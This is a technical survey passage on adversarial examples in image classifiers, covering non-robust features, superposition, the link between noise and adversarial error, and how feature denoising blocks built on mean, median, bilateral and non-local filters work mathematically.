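Any successful attack has to raise the score of a wrong class, so it is unsurprising that the change in the late layers points toward that class. This direction may only reflect quirks of one network's weights. A stricter test is whether the attack adds patterns that appear with the wrong class in real photographs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it does. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the two classes have the labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

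$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful when it still agrees after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unmodified images but not under attack. Fur texture might be an example, if a faint change to the pixels could make a dog's fur register as a cat's. The loss in ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

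To test whether attacks manipulate such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and replaced its label with the target. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

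| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with a random target for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet merges some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad groups. A new network learned to recognise real cats by training on pictures of other things that an attack had pushed towards "cat". This also worked when the new network had a different architecture from the one attacked.

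One objection is that a small perturbation may also shift robust features slightly towards the target, and the new network could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, which found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the experiment with random targets. The experiment with fixed targets is stronger evidence against the objection. In that version, every dog might get the label "cat", so the visible dog predicts "cat" perfectly during training. A network that relied on visible content would then call real dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The actual network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

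Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until its final activations in an adversarially trained network nearly matched those of the training image. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images produced a partly robust network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10. The network trained on rebuilt images had 42.2% accuracy under attack at ε = 3, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At ε = 8 its accuracy was only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues think the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, because robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. If so, it may be impossible to remove non-robust features without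 also removing some of what robust features depend on.

### Attacks that add no class pattern

The result on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that every attack works through non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They point to attacks that Preetum Nakkiran designed to fool one network and no others. A new network trained on the attacked images did not learn to classify clean images.

Crawford and colleagues confirmed both results. Training on ordinary attacks with random targets gave 62.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, close to the original 63.3%. When they designed the attacks not to transfer, accuracy was 11.3%, about the same as guessing. They call these attacks "adversarial bugs" because each exploits a weak spot in one particular set of weights.

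Ordinary attacks and attacks designed not to transfer also respond differently to small random changes. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had during training. Images from an ordinary PGD attack at ε = 16 kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time. Of the images from attacks designed not to transfer, only 4% kept it and 86% went back to the correct label. These fragile attacks are the best candidates for noise in the sense of carrying no class information.

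To find out how common they are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They averaged the four outputs and measured how far the average moved when the attacked image replaced the clean one:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\; \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}$$

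Here f̃ is the averaged output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' output about as much as replacing the image with a photograph of the target class would. A value near 0 means that the attack affected only the attacked network.

| ε | Ordinary network: successful attacks with a value below 0.1 | Adversarially trained network: successful attacks with a value below 0.1 |
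|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, weak attacks are often bugs, but strong ones almost never are. PGD seems to produce mostly class patterns once ε is large enough to allow them. For an adversarially trained network, bugs make up more than a third of the successful attacks at ε = 8, though fewer attacks succeed. The second case applies to denoising blocks, because Xie and colleagues train them on attacked images. These figures come from CIFAR-10, and the proportion may be different on ImageNet. The cut-off at 0.1 is also arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds.

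### The perturbation without the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared the attacked image with its parts. They gave VGG19, an ImageNet network, a clean image a, a second input b, and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 logits for each. They then calculated how closely the logits for the sum correlated with those for a and with those for b. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

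They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of photographs. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two photographs the same class as one of them. That photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases, so the correlation is a fair guide to which input dominates.

Gaussian noise barely changed the logits. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, but the logits for the noisy image had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean image. The logits for the noise alone had little in common with those for the noisy image. The 0.91 correlation comes from a single photograph, which Zhang and colleagues also used for the attacks in their main analysis.

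In contrast, when a universal perturbation (one that works on most images) targeted "sea lion", the logits for the attacked image closely followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the clean image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images act as noise to them. They used this idea to compute targeted universal perturbations on unrelated images instead of the network's training data.

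An ordinary PGD perturbation, computed for one image, looked much more like noise. The logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the attacked image, while the clean image's logits correlated more strongly. Yet the network still misclassified the attacked image. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with the image it was made for. They also point out a weakness in the test, which assumes that the image and the perturbation are independent even though the perturbation is computed from the image.

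This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that perturbations of this kind contain class information, because their training images always included the photograph. The network could therefore still learn patterns that appear only when the perturbation and photograph are combined. ReLUs can also explain why the photograph matters. In a linear network, adding δ would change the logits by the same amount on any image, including a blank one. In a network with ReLUs, the photograph determines which activations are above zero, and PGD fits δ to that arrangement. Without the photograph, different activations are above zero, and the perturbation loses much of its effect.

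In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of perturbation by repeating the training experiment with random targets on ten groups of ImageNet classes. The new network reached 74.5% accuracy on clean photographs when each image had its own perturbation, but only 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. Accuracy was between 57% and 61% when each perturbation had to work on two, four or eight images, and 34.3% when it had to work on sixteen.

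How meaningful a perturbation looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much class information it contains. Image-specific perturbations look like noise when viewed alone, but they contain more of what a new network can use to recognise real photographs than universal ones do. Universal perturbations are much easier for a person to interpret. Park and colleagues could make out bird and dog heads in magnified versions, and the most recognisable patches also had the most effect on the network. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent after being shifted sideways, whereas shifting image-specific ones by more than eight pixels reduced their success to chance.

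### Why a purposeful perturbation can look unstructured

Two recent papers suggest why the change in the feature maps looks messy. Both start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In these papers, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the image. A layer with 512 channels has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if the layer represents thousands of features, some of their directions must overlap.

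Suppose each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and an activation a_i, so that the layer's activations are h = Σ a_i v_i. A later layer that reads feature j by projecting h onto its direction gets

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each one by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully active. If the signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to a single filter with many pixels.

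In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis use this to explain why attacks look like noise. The features that an attack activates may share nothing except directions that overlap with the target's. The sum of many faint, unrelated patterns looks unstructured to a person, even though the attack has set the sign and strength of each. This explanation would also fit the uniform channel activity that Bai and colleagues found, and the nearly threefold rise in the number of active features under PGD in the last stage of a ResNet-18.

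To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Features can overlap more when fewer are active at once, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped at one arrangement, where features lie along the same line in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the comparison they show, interference between features was about twice as strong in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

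The evidence from the ResNet-18 is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure or change superposition there. They trained their sparse autoencoders on both ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and found that the activations of the adversarially trained networks were easier to reconstruct with the same number of features. Less superposition would explain this result, but the result doesn't establish that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable.

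Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attack itself. They trained small linear networks to choose among 6, 30 or 90 classes after compressing the input to 2, 10 or 30 dimensions. For a network with input weights W_e and a direction w_c for each class c, the perturbation that most increases the lead of class t over class s is

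$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}\,(w_t - w_s)$$

The change to each input is therefore proportional to the overlap between that input's direction and the line from one class to the other. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions scored 0. The changes would look arbitrary to anyone who did not know the directions. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

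They then tested image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, with a narrow layer inserted before the logits. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the true one and the target. One attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

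The strong result comes from an unusual network with only two dimensions, which limited it to 59% accuracy on clean images. The 0.16 result is closer to ordinary practice, since classifiers for ten classes usually have hundreds of dimensions before the logits. Stevinson and colleagues also tested networks without the narrow layer and found a correlation of 0.14, which rose to 0.79 when they penalised large weights so heavily that the network effectively used only six dimensions. In networks with 100 or 200 classes and an equal number of dimensions, the correlation was about a third. Overlap at the final layer therefore explains part of the pattern of an attack, and probably only a small part in a typical ten-class network. Earlier layers may have more overlap, but these tests did not cover them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but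 need not be the only cause.

Superposition and non-robust features are partly compatible. If the overlaps were different in every network, attacks on one would not work on another, and a new network could learn nothing general from them. In the small networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the input features were unrelated, and 98% when strong correlations between the features forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. The image classifiers also developed similar overlaps from one training run to the next, with classes such as cat and dog closer together.

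The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the pattern in the data, which a small change to the pixels can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern could be robust in a network that gives it a direction of its own. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain why training on mislabelled attacks works, but they did not test this, so the experiment remains better evidence for non-robust features than for superposition.

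### Errors under random noise

Adversarial images are closely related to random noise in one sense. Classifiers make some mistakes on noisy images, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that even a low error rate on these images implies that there are misclassified images very close to the clean one.

The argument is simplest for a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Let d be the ordinary Euclidean distance from the clean image to the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in every direction at once, but only its movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. That movement has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of noisy images crosses the boundary, then

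$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy image is much further away, because its distance from the clean image is σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that comes to 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs to move less than a twentieth as far as the noise does.

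Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions were classified as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189, while the noisy versions were about 31 away.

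A related theorem, which holds for a boundary of any shape, implies that if a classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy images lie within a distance of 0.23 of an error. To resist small adversarial perturbations of noisy images, a classifier would therefore have to make almost no mistakes on them.

The adversarial perturbation itself is still not random. When noise causes an error, a small part of it happens to point towards the boundary, and the rest has almost no effect. An adversarial perturbation consists almost entirely of the part that points towards the boundary. The geometry also doesn't explain why the boundary is where it is. Non-robust features could explain that, since a classifier that relies on them will have its boundary close to real images in the directions that change those features.

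The link suggests that training on noise should help against attacks and that training on attacks should help against noise, and Ford and colleagues found both. Training with Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, though adversarial training improved it more. Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit from training with noise, but their noise was no larger than the attack, while Ford and colleagues used standard deviations of up to 0.4, or about 100 steps. Ford and colleagues also tested several input defences that had already failed against stronger attacks, including the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

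### Could smoothing remove the perturbation?

A smoothing filter suppresses high-frequency content, meaning changes that happen quickly from one position to the next, and leaves gradual changes mostly intact. If adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency, smoothing would be a sensible defence even though the perturbations are not random.

Adversarial perturbations look like unstructured high-frequency noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis list this appearance among the facts that a theory of attacks should explain, but they did not measure it. When Niu and colleagues deleted frequency bands from the perturbation, accuracy recovered only once they also removed the low-frequency band, so the attack is not confined to high frequencies.

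Ford and colleagues tested their networks on 15 kinds of image damage and found indirect evidence that fine detail matters more than coarse structure. Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and especially blur, which destroys fine detail. It reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast, which alter an image over large areas. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate and the ordinary one about 85%. One interpretation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, where attacks do much of their damage, and more on coarse structure. Ford and colleagues regard the pattern as unexplained, and other differences between the types of damage could be responsible.

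These results are about pixels, but feature denoising filters the feature maps. One step across a res3 map corresponds to eight pixels in the image, so a 3×3 filter there combines information from an area at least 24 pixels wide. Fine detail in the image can produce a broad patch of activity in the map. For example, a channel that responds to a fine texture will be active wherever an attack adds that texture, and averaging neighbouring positions would leave the middle of the patch unchanged. Smoothing therefore works only if the feature perturbation varies quickly across the map itself. Xie and colleagues' pictures suggest that some of it does, but the researchers report no measurement.

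### Which senses of "noise" hold

The feature perturbation from a strong attack is noise in the sense of being large, which is the least informative of the four senses. It becomes large relative to the clean activations and, as the E_l curves showed, much larger than the effect of Gaussian noise.

The claim that perturbations produce activity away from the object is plausible, but it rests on a few pictures. Bai and colleagues' measurements support it only indirectly, because activity can spread evenly over the channels and still be on the object. The claim also depends on the assumption that regions without visible content should have weak activations. Nobody has shown that the activity in those regions changes the network's prediction.

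Adversarial perturbations are not random in the pixels. PGD fits them to the image and the weights so closely that shifting one by a few pixels can make it ineffective. It is still an open question whether the perturbation in a feature map varies enough between neighbouring positions for averaging to cancel part of it. If it does, a denoising operation would be useful even though the perturbation isn't random.

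Perturbations from most strong attacks on ordinary networks carry class information. A new network can learn from them to classify real photographs, which would be impossible if they carried none. Perturbations from very weak attacks, and from a sizeable minority of attacks on adversarially trained networks, come closer to carrying no class information. Removing everything that an attack exploits is therefore likely to reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat.

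## How does a denoising block work?

A denoising block filters a layer's feature maps, passes the result through a 1×1 convolution and adds the output to the layer's original maps. Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of filter: mean, median, bilateral and non-local means. All four come from image processing, where they are usually used to remove random errors from photographs. Each filter's form limits which perturbations it can remove, whatever the rest of the network learns.

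### From input to output

Write x_i for the activations of all channels at position i. In res3 there are 784 positions, and each x_i is a list of 512 numbers. The filter turns x_i into y_i, a list of the same length, and the block's output is

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

W is the learned weight matrix of the 1×1 convolution, which can strengthen some filtered channels and subtract others. By default, Xie and colleagues add four denoising blocks to a ResNet, one after the last residual block of each stage from res2 to res5. Each residual block ends with a ReLU, so the activations entering a denoising block are never negative.

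Only the filter is meant to remove noise. It can also suppress signal, so the skip connection keeps the original features and W sets the balance between the two. Xie and colleagues found that both parts were important when they tried removing them. But the skip connection also puts back whatever the filter removed. Suppose the features are a clean signal s plus a perturbation n, and a perfect filter returns s alone. If W just multiplies by a number w, the output is (1 + w)s + n. The perturbation stays the same size while the signal grows, so with w = 1, the perturbation is half as large relative to the signal as it was before.

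Transformers have the same arrangement, with a skip connection that adds each attention layer's input to its output. Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, derived a lower bound on how much this sum improves the ratio of signal to noise. If the filter multiplies the length of the signal by α without changing its direction, and multiplies the length of the noise by γ, their bound becomes

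$$\frac{\text{ratio after}}{\text{ratio before}} \ge \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\gamma}$$

For a perfect filter (α = 1, γ = 0), the improvement is a factor of two, as in the example with w = 1. If the filter shrinks signal and noise equally, the guaranteed improvement disappears. This algebra also holds for noise that isn't random, but randomness is usually what makes γ small when a filter averages many positions. An attacker with access to the network can look for perturbations that the filter shrinks no more than it shrinks the signal.

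The released code, a copy of which Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) include in their project *Feature Space Attack*, also applies batch normalisation after the 1×1 convolution. This rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned factor. The factor starts at zero, so z_i equals x_i until training changes the factor.

Xie and colleagues also published pictures of attacked feature maps before and after filtering. Much of the background activity is gone in the "after" pictures, but these show y, the filter's output. The next layer receives z, which still includes the unfiltered maps.

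### Mean and median filters

The mean filter replaces each activation with the average of the 3×3 patch around it, written Ω(i):

$$y_i = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} x_j$$

The median filter sorts the nine values and takes the middle one, separately for each channel:

$$y_i = \mathrm{median}\{x_j : j \in \Omega(i)\}$$

For example, a single row from one channel might contain three 6s that represent an object and two 3s that are false activations, with the row continuing as zeros on both sides. The filters in this example are three positions wide.

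| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median removes both spikes and leaves the object unchanged. The mean lowers each spike to 1 but spreads it over three positions, and it blurs the edges of the object. The row sums to 24 before and after averaging, so the mean spreads the false activity without reducing its total. The median would also remove a spike of 300, whereas the mean would turn it into three values of 100.

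The median fails when the false activations are wider. If the row contained 0 3 3 3 0, every 3 would have at least one other 3 beside it, so the median at each would still be 3 and the false run would pass unchanged. In two dimensions, a false value must fill at least five of the nine positions in a 3×3 window to survive. A 3×3 median therefore erases a 2×2 false patch completely but removes only the corners of a 3×3 patch. It also erases any line one position wide, even if the line is a real edge in the image.

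With the skip connection and w = 1, the median block outputs 3 + 0 = 3 at the spikes and 6 + 6 = 12 at the object. The spikes are now a quarter of the object's height instead of half, which makes the two easier for later layers to distinguish.

Median filters are a standard way to remove salt-and-pepper noise, in which scattered pixels turn black or white. They have rarely been used inside deep networks, and Xie and colleagues describe training networks that contain them as an open problem. One likely difficulty is that the gradient passes through only the middle value in each 3×3 patch, so the other eight values receive no gradient through the filter.

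Because the mean filter is linear, averaging a patch and then applying W gives the same result as a 3×3 convolution with weights W/9 at all nine positions. The skip connection adds 1 to the central weight that links each channel to itself. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with the same number of channels could therefore compute everything a mean-filter block computes. If the block helps, it must be because of what it makes easier to learn, since it adds no new kind of operation.

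Because the mean filter is linear, its effect on a perturbation also doesn't depend on the image. If a perturbation alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, each 3×3 patch contains five values of one sign and four of the other, so averaging shrinks the perturbation to a ninth of its size. A perturbation that adds 1 everywhere passes through unchanged. After res5, the network averages each feature map to a single number. Smoothing a map barely changes that average except through effects at the edges, so a mean filter does little at that point.

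### The bilateral filter

The blurring in the mean filter's output comes from averaging across the edge of the object. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, avoided this by giving each neighbour a weight that depends on both its distance and its similarity. For pixels with positions p and values x, their filter with Gaussian weights is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p_i-p_j\|^2}{2\sigma_d^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-x_j)^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)x_j$$

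where Z_i is the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one after division. The constants σ_d and σ_r set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in value. One of their examples is a boundary between a dark and a bright region that differ by 100 grey levels, with random noise of about 10 levels and σ_r = 50. A pixel across the boundary gets a similarity weight of about 0.14, while one on the same side typically gets about 0.96, so the boundary stays sharp.

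Tomasi and Manduchi explain that averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise because the noise at nearby pixels is less correlated than the signal. An attacker has no reason to choose a perturbation that meets this condition.

Similarity weights can also preserve a false activation. In the row above, suppose a three-wide bilateral filter has σ_r = 1 and weights all three positions equally by distance. The spike of 3 differs so much from the zeros beside it that they get almost no weight, and the filter only reduces it to 2.9. With σ_r = 3, the spike falls to 1.4, while the edges of the object stay at 5.6 instead of dropping to 4 as they do under the mean. A larger σ_r would lower the spike further but blur the object more. The filter treats small differences as noise and large ones as edges, so it tends to preserve an isolated strong activation as it would an edge.

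Xie and colleagues use a simpler version on a 3×3 patch:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Xie and colleagues drop the distance weight, and f measures how similar two positions are across all channels. Applying the same weight to every channel keeps each position's channel values together. Tomasi and Manduchi had found that smoothing red, green and blue separately creates colours at an edge that appear on neither side of it. The median filter in Xie and colleagues' block has a similar weakness, because it may take one channel's value from the left of an edge and another's from the right, giving a combination that no position had.

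### Non-local means

The bilateral filter only averages nearby positions. Buades, Coll and Morel (2005), in *A non-local algorithm for image denoising*, proposed averaging similar parts of an image however far apart they are. A brick wall, for instance, has many nearly identical bricks, and averaging them cancels random errors without blurring the mortar. Their filter compares the small square patch v(N_i) around pixel i with the patch around every other pixel j:

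$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v(N_i)-v(N_j)\|^2}{h^2}\right) v_j$$

The constant h controls how quickly the weight falls as patches become less alike. Comparing 7×7 patches is more reliable than comparing single pixels because one noisy value affects the result less. On a standard test photograph with added noise, non-local means had a mean squared error of 68, while four older filters had errors between 110 and 129.

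The method depends on the noise being random and independent of the image. Independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected squared distance between any two patches. Since every comparison increases by the same expected amount, the most similar patches tend to stay the most similar. An attacker's perturbation, however, can make two unrelated patches more alike, or two related ones less alike, and so change which positions the filter averages.

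For feature maps, Xie and colleagues replaced the patch of pixels with the list of channels at one position. This list already summarises a region of the image, so there is less need for a patch. The formula is the same as for their bilateral filter, except that j runs over every position in the map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{\text{all } j} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

They tried two choices for f, both adapted from Wang and colleagues, whose non-local networks classify videos.

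The Gaussian form is

$$f(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Z_i=\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)$$

where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions, called embeddings, and d is the number of channels. Dividing by Z_i makes this a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The embeddings let the network learn which channels should count towards similarity. Xie and colleagues found that the Gaussian form needs them to work well.

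The dot product θ(x_i)ᵀφ(x_j) takes the place of the squared distance because, as Wang and colleagues note, it is easier to implement on deep learning platforms. The two are not interchangeable. Leaving out the embeddings and the √d,

$$e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2} = e^{x_i^{\top}x_j}\; e^{-\|x_i\|^2/2}\; e^{-\|x_j\|^2/2}$$

The factor with x_i is the same for every j and cancels in the normalisation, but the factor with x_j does not. Leaving out the x_j factor gives extra weight to positions with large activations. Suppose x_i = (1, 0) and there is one other position, with features (5, 5). Weighting by distance gives nearly all the weight to x_i itself, whereas weighting by dot product gives (5, 5) 55 times as much weight as x_i. A strong false activation can therefore influence the average even at positions with very different features, unless the learned embeddings prevent this.

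Theory supports this kind of averaging when the noise is random. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) proves that layers of attention with skip connections improve the signal-to-noise ratio at a linear rate. The proof assumes that features are drawn from a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussian clusters with a limited amount of random noise, and these assumptions describe an attack poorly.

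### How this differs from self-attention

Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, uses the same softmax weights but averages a learned transformation of the features, W_V x_j, instead of the features themselves. The non-local blocks of Wang and colleagues also average transformed features. Xie and colleagues leave out this transformation, so each channel of y is an average of the same channel of x. They wanted the operation to clean the existing features without computing new ones.

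This distinction applies to the filter but largely disappears for the whole block. Averaging is linear, so it makes no difference whether the 1×1 convolution comes after it or before it:

$$W\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(W x_j)$$

Here w_ij is the normalised weight f(x_i, x_j)/Z_i. The right-hand side is self-attention with W as the learned transformation. Apart from the batch normalisation, a denoising block in its Gaussian form is therefore a self-attention layer with a skip connection. Wang and colleagues' version halves the number of channels before averaging and restores it afterwards, which restricts the transformations it can learn, while Xie and colleagues' W has no such restriction. The term "denoising" describes the intended role of one part of the calculation, but nothing in the mathematics stops the block from learning to do something else.

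### The dot-product form

The other choice drops the exponential and needs no embeddings:

$$f(x_i,x_j)=x_i^{\top}x_j, \qquad Z_i=N$$

where N is the number of positions. The weights no longer add up to one, so y is not strictly an average. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the operation still visibly suppresses noise. Rearranging the formula shows why it might. The product x_iᵀx_j is a single number, so it can move to the other side of x_j:

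$$y_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (x_i^{\top}x_j)\,x_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\,(x_j^{\top}x_i)=C\,x_i, \qquad C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}$$

C is a matrix with one row and one column per channel. Each entry is the average, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The filter multiplies the activations at every position by the same matrix C, which strengthens combinations of channels that are common across the image and weakens rare ones.

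A small illustration has four positions and two channels. The object activates the first channel at three positions, each with features (2, 0), and an attack produces one false activation, (0, 1). Then

$$C=\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

so the object's features become (6, 0) and the false one becomes (0, 0.25). The false activation was half as strong as the object and is now a twenty-fourth as strong.

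Now suppose the attacker also adds (0, 1) to the three object positions, making them (2, 1). The matrix changes to

$$C=\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}12&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and (2, 1) becomes (7.5, 4). The false part has grown fourfold, and relative to the object it has risen slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. The false pattern is now common, so the filter strengthens it too. The table adds the results for the Gaussian form, without embeddings and with d = 2.

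| | Features | Dot-product output | Gaussian output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false position: object | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | (1.96, 0.02) |
| One false position: false activation | (0, 1) | (0, 0.25) | (1.19, 0.40) |
| False pattern everywhere: object | (2, 1) | (7.5, 4) | (1.96, 1) |
| False pattern everywhere: other position | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |

In the first case, the Gaussian form reduces the false activation from 1 to 0.40, but it also mixes in activity from the object's channel at a position where there is no object. In the second case, the false channel is 1 everywhere, so any averaging leaves it at 1.

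The dot-product form can be described more generally through the eigenvectors of C, which are the channel patterns that C rescales without mixing. For a pattern u of length 1, the factor is

$$\lambda_u=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (u^{\top}x_j)^2$$

This factor is the pattern's average squared strength over the map, so an attacker can raise it by making the pattern more widespread or stronger. Suppose an object covers a fifth of the 784 positions in a res3 map with strength s, and a false pattern uses different channels. If the false pattern appears at a single position, it needs a strength of about 12.5s to get the same factor as the object. If it appears at every position, 0.45s is enough. A faint perturbation spread over the whole image therefore gets through this filter much more easily than a concentrated one.

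The filter's output also grows with the cube of the activations because y_i contains three factors of x, so raising every activation by 10% raises the output by 33%. An attack that makes activations larger overall therefore changes the balance between the filtered features and the skip connection, even if their pattern stays the same.

### The cost of comparing all positions

Non-local means takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of positions. Buades and colleagues limited the search to a window of 21×21 pixels, which still required 441 comparisons of 49 pixels each for every pixel in the image. Feature maps are smaller than photographs, so the block can compare every position with every other. The table shows the computation the Gaussian form requires for a 224×224 image, calculated from the map sizes of He and colleagues and the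 released code, in which the embeddings have half as many channels as the features.

| Stage | Positions | Pairs compared | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 3,136 | 9,834,496 | 3.8 billion |
| res3 | 784 | 614,656 | 0.47 billion |
| res4 | 196 | 38,416 | 0.06 billion |
| res5 | 49 | 2,401 | 0.007 billion |

The four filters need about 4.3 billion multiply-adds, nearly 90% of them in res2. The 1×1 convolutions and embeddings add another 1.6 billion. ResNet-152 needs 11.3 billion, so the four blocks increase the computation by roughly half.

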